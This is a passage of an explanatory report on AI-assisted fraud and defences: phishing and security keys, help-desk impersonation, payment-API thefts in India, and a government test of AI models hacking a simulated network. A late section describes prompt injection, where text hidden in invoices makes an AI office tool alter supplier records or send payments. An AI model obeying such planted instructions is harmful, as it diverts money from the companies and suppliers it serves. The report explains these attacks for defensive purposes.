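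The label can also include too much, since a complaint about a worthless investment in an "AI trading" company refers to AI even if the criminals used none. If they did use AI, the FBI counts the whole loss, even though an ordinary email might have worked as well. The breakdown by type is incomplete too, as its entries add up to only about 13,500 complaints and $799 million. Some of the remaining complaints and losses may belong to business email compromise.

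Counts outside the United States vary even more. Hong Kong police had recorded three deepfake frauds by the end of May 2024, including the Arup case. The legislator who asked for that figure had cited a study that reported a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the city within a year. Police counted cases that victims reported or detectives uncovered. A study that counted attempts, for example, could find many more.

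The Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group, has tried to correct for victims who never report a crime. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports the group's estimate of $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud in 2025. The group's estimates for AI-enabled fraud and for all online crime are both about seven times the FBI's figures, so it appears to have multiplied both figures by the same factor. That would allow for unreported crimes, but not for victims who reported a fraud without knowing that AI was involved.

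## Login codes and security keys: the Twilio and Cloudflare attacks

Some login devices can protect an account even after an employee has given away the password. In the summer of 2022, criminals sent similar text messages to staff at the American companies Twilio, which sends texts and calls for other businesses, and Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds them up. People at both companies typed their passwords into a fake login page. The criminals got into Twilio but not into Cloudflare, where every login also required a security key, a small device that an employee connects to a computer or phone.

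### Similar messages, different results

The table draws on Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022) and on the account that Cloudflare (2022) published the day after Twilio's breach became known.

| | Twilio | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Hundreds, to current and former staff, in mid-July | More than 100, to staff and their relatives, on 20 July |
| Who entered a password | "Some" employees | Three employees |
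| Second proof at login | Not stated; Twilio gave all staff security keys afterwards | Security key |
| First sign of trouble | Unauthorised access, noticed on 4 August | Reports from staff, within about a minute |
| Result | Intruders reached the accounts of 209 customers and 93 users of its login-code app | No system compromised |

The companies differed in more than their login devices, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the devices. Cloudflare encouraged staff to report anything odd, and its round-the-clock security team blocked the fake site within two or three minutes of the first messages. The criminals used several fake sites against Twilio, and had probably also tricked one of its employees by telephone in June. Twilio has not disclosed how many employees entered passwords in July.

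Even so, Cloudflare's login records show that the attacker had the correct passwords and failed to log in only because the security key was missing. An attacker can use a stolen login code in less than a minute, and the security team did not finish resetting the stolen passwords until 47 minutes after the first report, although it had begun suspending affected accounts earlier. Cloudflare also credits several of its own products with helping, and that praise deserves more caution.

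### Why a user can pass on a code

Many companies use a one-time code as the second proof of identity. An app or a small code generator shares a secret number with the website, and both combine it with the current time to calculate the same short code. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) note that these codes change every 30 to 60 seconds, while a code sent by text message may stay valid for hours or days.

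A correct code proves that someone has just read it from the right device, but not that they typed it into the right website. Cloudflare described how criminals can exploit this. An employee enters a password on a fake login page, and the criminal immediately enters it on the real one. The real website asks for a code. The employee expects this and types the code into the fake page, and the criminal uses it before it expires.

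Criminals can now rent the tools for this kind of attack. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* describes Tycoon2FA, a phishing service that appeared in August 2023 and became one of the most widespread of its kind. The service places the criminal's server between the victim and the real website.

Twilio did not say whether its employees had passed on one-time codes. It cited researchers who found that the wider campaign collected these codes along with passwords, so the employees probably did pass them on, but this is unconfirmed.

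The breach also put other companies' codes at risk. Twilio owns Authy, an app that generates login codes, and the intruders added their own devices to 93 Authy accounts. Twilio also delivered text-message codes for Okta, whose login service many companies use. Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine* reports that the intruders accessed data relevant to Okta.

### Why people approve prompts they should refuse

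Some companies replace the code with an approval prompt, a message on the employee's phone that lets them allow or refuse a login. The prompt can show the location and type of the device logging in, which gives a careful user a reason to refuse.

However, a criminal who has the password can send one prompt after another. The employee may approve one by mistake, because they assume the system is faulty, or to stop the phone buzzing. Uber reported in September 2022 that one of its contractors had received repeated login requests and eventually accepted one, which let the attacker in.

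Suppose an employee has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of approving any one false prompt. After 50 prompts, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If the company blocks further prompts after three refusals, the chance is about 6%. The real risk may rise with each prompt as the employee gets tired of refusing.

Some systems make the user type a number from the login page into their phone. This prevents careless approvals, because a user who is not logging in has no number to type. But a criminal can still trick a user who is on a fake login page by copying the number from the real page onto the fake one.

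### How a security key works

When an employee registers a security key with a website, the device creates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to the website, which can use it to check the device's signatures but not to produce them. The device ties the pair to the website's address.

Each login then has four steps:

1. The website sends the browser a challenge, which is a new random number.
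2. The browser adds the address of the page that is open.
3. The employee touches the device, which uses the private key for that address to sign the challenge and the address together.
4. The website checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the signed address is its own and the challenge is the one it just sent.

A signature is the result of a calculation that is easy to check but hard to imitate. In a simplified example, the private key is 7 and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. Suppose the challenge and the genuine address together reduce to 4. The device calculates 4^7 = 16,384, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 16. The website calculates 16^3 = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the original number.

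If the device had signed a fake address, the number might have been 5 instead of 4. The signature would then be 14, and the website's check would give 5, so the website would refuse the login. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key from the public one. Real devices use vastly larger numbers, and usually a different formula, to make that impractical.

In practice, the device gives a fake page no signature at all. A criminal can copy the genuine challenge to the fake page, but the browser sends the device the fake page's address, and the device has no private key for that address. The employee has no code to read out and cannot override the result. A criminal cannot reuse a signature from an earlier login either, because every login has a new challenge.

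A passkey works the same way, but the private key is usually stored in a phone, a computer or a password manager, and the owner unlocks it with a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. A 2019 case study about Google on the website of the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard, counted phones and built-in fingerprint readers as phishing-resistant, along with separate keys. Many passkeys synchronise between their owner's devices, which makes losing a phone less of a problem, but the account that synchronises them also needs good protection.

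### Why the case matters for phishing with AI

AI played no known part in the 2022 attacks, which took place before the release of ChatGPT. The case is still relevant because a security key's protection does not depend on how convincing the phishing message is. AI can make the message more fluent and personal, and send it to more people, but the browser still gives the key the fake site's address, so the login fails.

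At Cloudflare, at least 76 employees received the texts and three of them, about 4%, entered their passwords. If AI had written more persuasive messages and deceived 30 employees, the criminals still could not have logged in with the stolen passwords. Acting faster would not have helped either, because the login did not use a code that expired. An attacker would have had to forge a signature, find a flaw in the browser or the device, or bypass the login.

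Microsoft's recent findings support this reasoning. Microsoft (2026) concluded from its own attack exercises that AI makes existing attacks take much less effort but does not create a new class of attack. In another summary of the year's threats, Microsoft still counted phishing-resistant MFA and passkeys among the best safeguards, although AI had changed the speed, scale and personalisation of deceptive messages.

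### What Google measured in 2018

The most detailed comparison of login methods is old, covering more than 350,000 attempts to hijack Google accounts between February and May 2018. Doerfler and colleagues counted how often hijackers failed to supply the further proof of identity that Google requested when a login looked suspicious. The table shows the share of attempts that each method stopped, with the margin of error where it exceeded one percentage point.

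| Extra proof | Automated bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of last login | 100% (± 28) | 10% (± 2) | Too few cases |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% (± 6) |
| Code from an app | 100% (± 3) | 94% (± 7) | Too few cases |
| Approval prompt | 100% | 99% | 90% (± 9) |
| Security key | 100% (± 25) | 100% (± 28) | Both of two attacks |

The perfect record of security keys is weak evidence on its own, because few of the accounts under attack had a key. It is credible because the signature mechanism should produce that result. Google's experience with its own staff is also consistent with it. downes.ca's *Mandatory keys cut successful phishing attacks on Google to zero* relays the company's statement that it had confirmed no account takeovers since it made keys compulsory for more than 85,000 employees in 2017.

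The 96% figure for text-message codes reflects how the hijackers behaved as well as how strong the codes were. In 38% of the phishing cases, the hijacker skipped the request for a code and looked for another way in. Criminals who rent a service that relays codes don't need to skip the request, so text-message codes would probably stop fewer attacks today.

Targeted attackers got past text-message codes much more often than bulk attackers did. At Google's rates, 1,000 targeted attempts would produce 240 hijacked accounts, compared with 40 for 1,000 bulk attempts. Targeted attacks were rare in 2018. Thomas and Moscicki (2019), in *New research*, estimated that one user in a million faced them, some from groups that charged about $750 to break into a single account and kept trying for a month or more. If AI makes such persistence cheap, criminals could target ordinary employees in the same way.

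### Protection and adoption in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft (2025) puts the protection from modern MFA at more than 99%, but this figure is less informative than it seems because it covers MFA in general, not just phishing-resistant methods. Over 97% of the login attacks Microsoft recorded between April and June 2025 were attempts to guess or reuse passwords. Any second proof of identity stops most of these, even a code that a user could be tricked into passing on. Only 0.24% of the attacks relayed a login through a fake page.

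Relay attacks can still matter despite their small share of attempts. A bot can try millions of passwords in the time it takes to deceive one person, so password guessing dominates any such count. A count of successful break-ins would be more useful, but Microsoft's breakdown does not include one.

Large organisations can switch to phishing-resistant logins. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that these logins now cover 99.97% of the company's user-device combinations. The exceptions still need attention. In a hypothetical company with 200,000 such combinations, 0.03% would leave 60 without phishing-resistant logins, and an attacker could find them.

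Most organisations are much further behind. *'The gap was not the awareness'* (Sataua, 2026) describes a July survey of 1,890 technology and security professionals at companies with at least 500 employees. About 23% said their employer did not require MFA for every application, yet 88% considered their company secure. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 87% of the respondents knew about passkeys, but 43% still logged in to work with a password.

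Yubico, which sells security keys, commissioned the survey with Okta, and both benefit if companies feel unprotected. The survey's finding that 44% of companies had let through an AI-driven phishing attack is particularly doubtful, because recipients can rarely tell whether AI wrote a message.

Other evidence points to slow adoption. *Financial institutions stumbling into phishing-resistant MFA gaps, report warns* (Jadhav, July 2026) describes patchy use of phishing-resistant MFA among financial institutions, which have more to lose than most. *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) cites figures from the password manager company Dashlane showing that passkey logins had doubled from a low level.

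### Stealing a session after the login

After a successful login, a website gives the browser a token, a piece of data that identifies the session. The browser sends the token back with each request, so the website does not need a new signature from the security key for every page. A thief who copies the token can use the account without a password or key until the session ends.

Malicious software on the employee's computer can steal such tokens. In Microsoft's 2025 figures, this kind of theft accounted for 2.4% of attacks on logins, ten times the share of relay attacks. Microsoft expects it to become more common as phishing-resistant MFA makes passwords less useful. Criminals can also persuade a user to grant a malicious app access to the account, and the app can keep that access even after the user changes the password.

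The criminals who targeted Cloudflare used a page that asked for an employee's password and code, then offered a download of remote-access software that would have let them control the employee's computer. No employee got that far, and Cloudflare says its security software would have blocked the installation.

Companies can limit the damage by ending sessions sooner, or by tying each token to one device so that a copy does not work elsewhere. Both measures depend on the website or login service, not on the security key. Security keys also do not protect machine credentials, because nobody is there to touch the key when a program logs in automatically.

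### Weaker ways into the same account

A security key protects an account only if the website requires it. If the website also accepts a text-message code, an attacker can use a fake page to tell the user that the key isn't working and ask for the code instead. Thomas and Moscicki therefore limited their claim to people who used only security keys, none of whom fell victim to targeted phishing during the study. In November 2026, CISA likewise told organisations to adopt phishing-resistant MFA and remove older login methods.

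Removing every alternative to security keys is difficult because people lose their keys or leave them at home. In Google's study, users who had chosen two-factor login passed only 67% of the requests for a security key. Everyone who tried the key succeeded, so in the other cases people had given up or chosen another method. A company can reduce this problem by registering two keys for each employee, with the spare kept in a safe place.

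Criminals also use the move to passkeys as a pretext. *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) describes criminals who deceived people with messages about passkeys, then kept access to the victims' accounts through their MFA settings. The intruders at Twilio also gained lasting access by adding devices to Authy accounts. A request to register a new device therefore needs at least as strong a check as an ordinary login.

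### The Marks and Spencer attack

Someone who has lost every means of logging in has to ask a person at the help desk to remove the old key or password and let them set up a new one. If the caller is a criminal, the help desk may register the criminal's device, and every later login will look genuine.

The attack on the British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) in April 2025 is the usual example. The fullest public account is the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). In it, M&S's chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs that intruders had got in on 17 April through "sophisticated impersonation". They had posed as a particular person whose details they knew, and a third party was also involved. M&S noticed the intruders two days later, on Easter Saturday.

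According to press reports, the impersonator persuaded an IT help desk to reset a login. This is consistent with Norman's evidence that the criminals did not simply turn up and ask for a new password, though he did not say whom they approached. He said that M&S used two-factor login, but not whether this meant codes, prompts or security keys. The case therefore shows that impersonation can get around two-factor login, but not that it defeated a security key.

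M&S expected to lose about £300 million in profit before any insurance payment. Much of the disruption came from its decision to contain the attack by shutting down systems, which stopped online sales. Norman said that 50,000 people worked on the company's systems, and that an attacker needed to be lucky with only one of them.

AI had no known role in the M&S attack either, but it could make this kind of attack easier. A cloned voice can help a caller pass as an employee, and an AI agent can collect the personal details that a help desk asks for. The help desk can protect against this with the same out-of-band check that would have helped Arup, by ending the call and ringing the employee on a number already on file. For accounts with wide powers, it could also ask the employee's manager to confirm the request or require the employee to appear in person.

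### Two small devices

A fake login page can defeat a code generator but not a security key, even though both are physical devices that fit on a keyring. Unlike a firewall, the key also does not have to accept traffic from strangers on the internet.

Physical devices can work against criminals who use AI. A security key protects against fake login pages almost regardless of how convincing the criminal's message is, and it worked at Cloudflare after three people had fallen for a fake login page, the mistake that training tries to prevent. But if a company buys keys and still lets its help desk reset an account after a convincing phone call, its security depends on the judgement of the person who answers the phone instead of the employee at the login page.

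## Unauthorised payments through automated business processes in India

Many payments now begin with one program logging in to another, and security keys do not protect such logins. In the autumn of 2026, criminals exploited this kind of automation to take money from Indian lenders and payment companies. Some sent requests that payment software accepted as genuine, and others changed the records the software relied on. Unlike the fraud at Arup, neither method requires deceiving an employee.

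### What CERT-In reported

India's national cyber agency, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), warned on 9 October of unauthorised transfers through financial companies' payment APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends payment instructions to another. Business Standard's *Cert-In warns banks, fintech firms of AI-driven fund transfer fraud* (2026) reports that the agency named the campaign Crafty Falcon in an update on 4 November. The attackers used free AI tools, including ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI. Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026) lists non-bank lenders, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges among the targets.

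In an advisory dated 20 November, CERT-In extended the warning beyond finance. Criminals had also triggered payments at technology companies that support government-linked payments and at platforms that pay other firms' suppliers. They had altered business records, or the settings that determine who approves a payment, and the normal process then paid out the money.

It is uncertain whether AI played any part in these later thefts. CERT-In's November advisory also reported attacks by AI agents, but CERT-In found these through "separate threat-hunting activities" and did not link them to the altered records. Some news reports, including The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026), merged the two findings. KBY Technologies' *CERT-In Advisory* (2026) instead noted that there could be one campaign or two. The evidence that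 AI helped to steal money therefore comes mainly from the Crafty Falcon attacks on financial firms.

The attackers in that campaign often got in through systems for testing new software. A test system handles no real money, so its owner may guard it less carefully. But some test systems shared credentials or network connections with the live system, which let the intruders reach it. India's cybercrime coordination centre, I4C, also blamed unpatched software and badly configured servers, the same weaknesses that British and American agencies found.

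AI made the attacks faster. The Hacker News quotes CERT-In as finding that the time from first access to final impact had fallen "from days to a few hours". The attackers also chose weekends and holidays, when fewer people were watching.

Some victims had already received a warning and made repairs. According to Business Standard, attackers deliberately returned to certain companies, including some that had not fixed every weakness. A stolen credential can also keep working after a repair, as may have happened to some firewall owners in the FortiBleed campaign.

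India's central bank had anticipated the danger. KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-Accelerated Cyber Threats and Related Safeguards* (2026) describes two advisories, one sent to commercial banks in April and another for non-bank payment operators. Most non-bank lenders belong to neither group. VCCircle's *RBI tightens cyber checks on lenders after spate of hacks* (2026) reports that by 30 October the central bank was asking banks to prove that they complied with existing rules.

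### How much money did the companies lose?

CERT-In did not disclose how much money the attackers took in the incidents behind its November advisory, or which organisations paid it, according to Business Standard's *CERT-In flags unauthorised payment transactions, warns of AI cyberattacks* (2026). I4C mentioned only "multi-crore" transactions, which could mean any amount from 20 million rupees upwards, since a crore is 10 million.

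In late October, the newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) put small lenders' losses from the attacks at more than ₹300 crore, very roughly $30 million. In mid-November, Madhyamam (2026) gave the same figure for a three-month period. The attacks had continued in between, so a new count should have been higher, and the two newspapers may have relied on the same source.

Jagran's *साइबर ठगों के निशाने पर फाइनेंस कंपनियां* (2026) reports that criminals using AI took more than ₹65 crore from 12 finance companies in and around Delhi in three months, an average of about ₹5.4 crore each. At that average, a national loss of ₹300 crore would mean about 55 victims, but there is no official count to check this against.

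Apraj (2026), in *Cyber Fraudsters Hack Fintech Firm’s Network, Divert ₹5.23 Crore*, reports that Niyogin Fintech allegedly lost ₹5.23 crore in 21 transfers through its online banking portal to accounts at nine banks. The company discovered the theft in a reconciliation audit, which compares the payments a company made with those it should have made. No role for AI has been confirmed.

Such an audit may come too late to recover the money. According to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In, I4C warn financial firms of AI-driven cyberattacks, unauthorised fund transfers* (2026), the thieves in the Indian campaign sent the money to mule accounts, which people lend or sell to criminals, and then quickly withdrew it or moved it on.

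### How a false payment passes the checks

In a hypothetical company, software pays suppliers every Friday in four steps:

1. The accounting program selects the approved invoices that are due.
2. It looks up each supplier's bank account in the company's records.
3. It sends the list to the payment program, with a key that proves where the list came from.
4. The payment program checks the key, the format and the approvals, and instructs the bank.

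If an intruder changes a supplier's account number on Tuesday, all four steps still work as designed on Friday. The invoice is real, a manager approved it and the key is valid, but the money goes to the intruder. The company may not find out until the supplier complains.

A clerk who had paid the supplier for years might have noticed the new bank. But many clerks would have copied the number from the same record, so automation is only part of the problem. It also increases the possible loss, because software can pay hundreds of false accounts in one night.

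The table compares this method with a false request sent using a stolen key, assuming that the intruder controls one of the company's systems but not all of them.

| Check | False request with a stolen key | Real payment, altered record |
|---|---|---|
| The key is valid | Passes | Passes |
| The amount matches an approved invoice | Usually fails | Passes |
| Another employee approves in the same system | Fails, unless the intruder can also approve | Usually passes |
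| The account matches a record kept elsewhere | Fails | Fails |

For this reason, CERT-In told organisations to verify the underlying records and the authority for a payment as well as the request. KBY Technologies advises companies that pay through an outside provider to compare payment instructions with a record that nobody can alter from inside the provider's systems, and to independently confirm any change to a recipient or an approver.

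### Machine credentials

The number of machine credentials can grow much faster than the number of programs that need them. If every program in a company connected to every other, ten programs would have 45 connections and 50 would have 1,225. Real companies have fewer connections than this, but a payment platform may also need credentials for banks, customers and cloud services.

Many of these credentials stay valid for years. Replacing one can stop every program that uses it, and staff may not know which programs those are. A company usually closes an employee's account when the employee leaves, but a key the employee created for a program may keep working.

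The FBI gave no figures in its December notice for how many machine credentials exist or how often criminals misuse them. A single stolen credential can do great damage, as when the ShinyHunters affiliate took over a victim's cloud systems.

The FBI advised organisations to replace permanent credentials with tokens that expire quickly and permit only a specific task. For example, a reporting program could receive a token that lets it read one customer's invoices for 15 minutes. Anyone who found the token in an old file a month later could not use it.

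A short token lifetime is less useful against an intruder who is still inside the system. An AI agent can use a stolen token within seconds, and an intruder who controls the reporting program can make it request another. Narrow permissions still help, because tokens that only allow the program to read invoices cannot authorise a payment, however many the intruder obtains.

### Limits on amounts and speed

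Narrow permissions cannot completely protect programs that must be able to make payments. A company can also limit how much these programs pay and how quickly. The Niyogin theft averaged about ₹2.5 million per transfer. With a limit of ₹1 million per transfer, the thieves would have needed at least 53 transfers instead of 21, which software could easily make.

A limit on the daily total would have worked better. Suppose a company lets its programs send at most ₹5 million a day to new or recently changed accounts. If a theft began early on Saturday and staff discovered it on Monday morning, the thieves could have taken at most three days' allowance, or ₹15 million, compared with the ₹52.3 million that Niyogin allegedly lost. The limit works at the weekend without anyone on duty, but it must be set where the intruder cannot change it, such as at the bank.

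Lenders would find such a limit hard to use, because they routinely pay new accounts. A company that lends ₹200 million a day to new borrowers would need a limit above that amount, and a thief could take several times Niyogin's loss without reaching the limit. The company would have to rely more on checking each payment against a separate record of approved loans.

### Instructions hidden in emails and invoices

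Companies have begun to use AI tools for office work that involves reading, such as sorting customers' emails or entering invoices into the accounts. Outsiders can hide instructions in the material these tools process, as the FBI warned. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

An instruction written into an invoice can cause an unauthorised payment when a language model processes the invoice, because the model receives its owner's instructions and the invoice as the same kind of text. Ordinary accounting software treats everything in an invoice's address field as an address, but a language model interprets the whole document and may follow a sentence that looks like an instruction. A person checking the same invoice may not see that sentence, for example if it is the same colour as the page.

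A successful attacker doesn't need to steal a credential, because the tool already has one. If the tool can edit supplier records, a misleading invoice could cause it to change an account number, just as an intruder could. The FBI gave no examples of successful attacks, and CERT-In did not list hidden instructions among the methods it had observed in India, so this is a warning about a known weakness, not an explanation of the Indian thefts.

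A company could tell the tool to ignore instructions in documents, or use software to look for them. Both make an attack harder, but the tool may still misjudge an instruction worded in a new way. The FBI therefore recommended a restriction that does not depend on the tool's judgement. It said any system that reads untrusted outside material should be "architecturally barred" from making payments, modifying records or changing settings without human validation.

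The tool that reads invoices would have no credentials to make payments or edit supplier records. It could only fill in a form with the supplier's name, the amount and the account number. A simple program would compare the form with the order and the supplier record, and a person would examine any difference. Hidden text in an invoice could still make the tool enter a false account number, but the comparison would reveal it.

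### Why the FBI wants people in one decision and not the other

In the same notice, the FBI recommended that software isolate machines without waiting for a person, but that people validate payments before AI tools make them. These recommendations are consistent because an intruder can spread while an analyst considers an alert, whereas a thief gains nothing while a payment waits for approval.

A wrongly ended session is easy to undo, but money that software wrongly sends to a mule account may be gone within the hour. Software can also hold a suspicious payment automatically until a person decides whether to release it, which combines both pieces of advice.

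Delaying payments can cause problems, however. A borrower may have chosen a lender because it pays within minutes, and employees need their wages on payday. An attacker could also trigger automatic holds to disrupt a company. Human validation is therefore easiest to justify for payments that are large, unusual or based on a recent change to a record.

### When approval becomes a formality

Human validation fails if the approver sees only what the intruder has altered. A manager who compares a payment with a false supplier record will find that they match. Adding approvers does not help if they all use the same screen. As KBY Technologies reports, CERT-In warned that several approvals within one provider's system may give no protection if an intruder controls that system. The intruder could even assign the approver role to an account they control.

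The number of requests also matters. Suppose a company makes 2,000 payments a day and one in 100,000 is fraudulent. Checking each for three minutes would take 100 hours a day, or 17 people working six hours each, and together they would see one fraud every 50 working days. Most would soon stop looking closely. If they check only the 40 daily payments that go to new or changed accounts, the work takes two hours a day. If the fraud is always among those 40, they would find one fraud in every 2,000 payments they check, which is still rare enough to make approval a habit.

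Mistaken recommendations from an AI tool can also mislead approvers, as they misled many of the analysts in Bono's experiment with suspicious emails. Text hidden in an invoice may also influence a tool's summary of it, which is a problem for an approver who sees only the summary.

Approval is more useful if the approver has to do something that the intruder cannot prepare for in advance. If a supplier's account number changes, for example, the approver could call the supplier on the number in a signed contract stored outside the payment system. A company can also test its approvers by occasionally sending them a false request, with the payment blocked, and counting how many they stop. If they approve nearly all of them, the approval step delays payments and provides very little protection.

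## Taking systems off the internet: measures and evidence

Payment checks and limits reduce the damage an intruder can do after getting in, while taking a system off the internet can prevent the intrusion, because outsiders cannot directly attack a system they cannot reach. On 1 December 2026, Peter Haigh urged all organisations to reassess their risks and reduce their exposure in the NCSC blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Two AI models had just broken into a simulated network that its designers had tried to make secure.

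### The Zero Energy test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest range so far. Zero Energy imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI deliberately left a way into its earlier ranges, but it did not plant one in Zero Energy.

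*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build the network and the NCSC helped review its design. The network had separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated computer for administrators, and security software on individual machines. The models started without any login, and AISI gave them no help beyond their goal, which was to gain an administrator's control of the research section.

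AISI tested three OpenAI models, with the safeguards against hacking that apply in public use switched off.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row would happen less than one time in 20 if the model's true success rate were below about 78%, but they do not prove that it always succeeds.

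Both Astra models formed theories about the network's weaknesses, tested them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. By contrast, the criminals' frameworks of autumn 2026 mostly relied on known techniques.

### What the test left out

Zero Energy's security software ran automatically, but no person or AI system watched its alerts or responded to them. AISI therefore drew no conclusion about whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or cause harm on a live network.

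Even the fastest run took more than four hours, while the defender in the earlier invented example needed two, which suggests that a defender could have made a difference. A secure design that fails to keep an intruder out may still slow them down, but the delay helps only if someone receives an alert early and acts on it.

The NCSC expects attacks of this kind to be detectable, and an outside test of GPT-6 Astra gives that view some support. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 52% on tasks that involved evading detection, barely more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although it was much better than the older model at breaking into Zero Energy. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. Irregular's and AISI's tests may have used different standards, since AISI had to switch off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons and used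 updates from before September 2026.

A mistake in the set-up, which matters most for the question of internet exposure, let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into internet-facing machines. AISI compared the models' position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. The test is therefore better evidence of what a model can do inside a network than of whether it can get in from the internet. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

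The range was also small, with no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer possible ways in but also less to search. AISI considers the result a minimum, because a larger budget or a human helper might improve on it.

Criminals cannot simply repeat the test with the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which refuses more requests for help with hacking. Models that anyone can download are weaker. NIST, the US standards agency, gave the open model Kimi K3 ten attempts at The Last Ones, an easier AISI range with a planted route and no defenders. It succeeded once, while the best closed models had succeeded six or seven times in ten. However, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC expects open models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027.

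The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British companies' networks, especially those that fall short of its basic standards. It did not treat the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

### How each measure closes or lengthens a route

The NCSC told organisations to start with systems connected to the internet, then deal with old equipment, then strengthen everything else. The American agencies give similar advice. The example of a small fictional company shows how the main measures work.

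The company wants to protect its customer database, which accepts connections from its website and from every computer on the office network. Outsiders can reach the website, a remote-access gateway for staff, the firewall's management page and an old supplier portal that everyone has forgotten. An intruder therefore has four routes:

- Website, then database
- Gateway, then office network, then database
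- Management page, then office network, then database
- Supplier portal, then office network, then database

The company now applies five measures in turn.

| Measure | What the company does | Routes from the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists everything outsiders can reach and finds the portal | Four, all now known |
| Removal | Switches off the portal | Three |
| Private route for administration | Accepts changes to the firewall only from a separate internal network | Two |
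| Separation | Makes office computers go through a guarded server to reach the database | Two, one of them longer |
| Least privilege | Lets the website fetch only the record of the customer who is logged in | Two, one leading to much less data |

An inventory does not close any route of attack by itself, but the later steps depend on it. The FBI advises organisations to include systems that a central IT department may overlook, such as those behind mobile apps, sales tools and links to suppliers. It recommends private access for cloud consoles and backup systems as well as firewalls.

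Separation gives the defender time, as in the earlier race example, but only if the guarded server requires a different login. If it accepts an administrator's password that the intruder has already stolen, the intruder may get in within seconds.

Least privilege means giving each person, program or device only the access it needs. CISA applies this to public-facing appliances as well as employees. If an intruder takes over a company's gateway, the damage depends partly on which internal systems the gateway is allowed to contact.

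The FBI also recommends starting repairs with weaknesses on a path to critical systems. Suppose the forgotten portal has a minor flaw and a test computer with no connection to anything important has a severe one. A technician following the FBI's advice would repair the portal first, whereas one working by severity alone would start with the test computer.

### Why the number of exposed systems matters

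The risk grows with the number of exposed systems, just as it does with the number of people who receive a phishing email. If an organisation keeps each of n systems secure with probability p, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is

1 − p^n.

If an organisation has 200 systems online and each independently has a 99% chance of staying secure, the chance that at least one is breached is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. With 40 systems, it is 33%. To reach 33% with all 200 online, the organisation would have to raise each system's chance of staying secure to about 99.8%, and switching off systems nobody needs may be easier.

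This formula also assumes that systems are independent and gives them all equal weight, but one careless administrator can misconfigure many systems in the same way. The NCSC suggests moving many internet systems behind a company VPN or a central login. This leaves fewer systems exposed but makes the remaining gateway more valuable to an intruder, and the FortiGate campaign showed that intruders can get in through such a gateway. The exchange makes sense if the organisation can patch and watch one gateway much better than 30 separate services. The NCSC asks organisations to patch such systems within hours, while CISA allows federal agencies three days for the most dangerous flaws.

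AI can help defenders find weaknesses they have missed. AISI staff spent two weeks using advanced models to look for configuration errors in a test copy of their own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. The FBI also recommends automated testing, because occasional tests by human experts measure resistance only to attackers who work at human speed.

### Would good practice have prevented nearly everything?

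Other evidence supports the NCSC's judgement of 24 November that good practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses* (Hinton, 2026) reports, citing the NCSC's annual review, that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a remote-access service. During security tests in the summer, AI models from several companies reached real systems. In most of those cases, Martin writes, they used basic means such as exposed logins.

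But good practice can't always block a familiar method of entry. An attacker can exploit a public-facing application before its maker has written a patch, and phishing still deceives trained employees. The 88% figure therefore shows how little attackers' methods of entry have changed, but it doesn't measure how many incidents good practice would have stopped.

In hindsight, investigators may overestimate how much disconnecting one system would have helped. If an intruder used a forgotten supplier portal, switching it off would have closed that route, but the intruder might have used a gateway instead. AI agents make this more likely because they let an attacker try many routes with little effort. Preventing the intrusion may therefore require closing every route.

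The NCSC mostly hears about attacks that succeed or cause alarm. A better test of its statement would compare how often agents attacked well-run organisations with how often they got in, but the agency has published no such figures. "Good practice" is also so broad that an investigator can nearly always find some part of it that a victim neglected.

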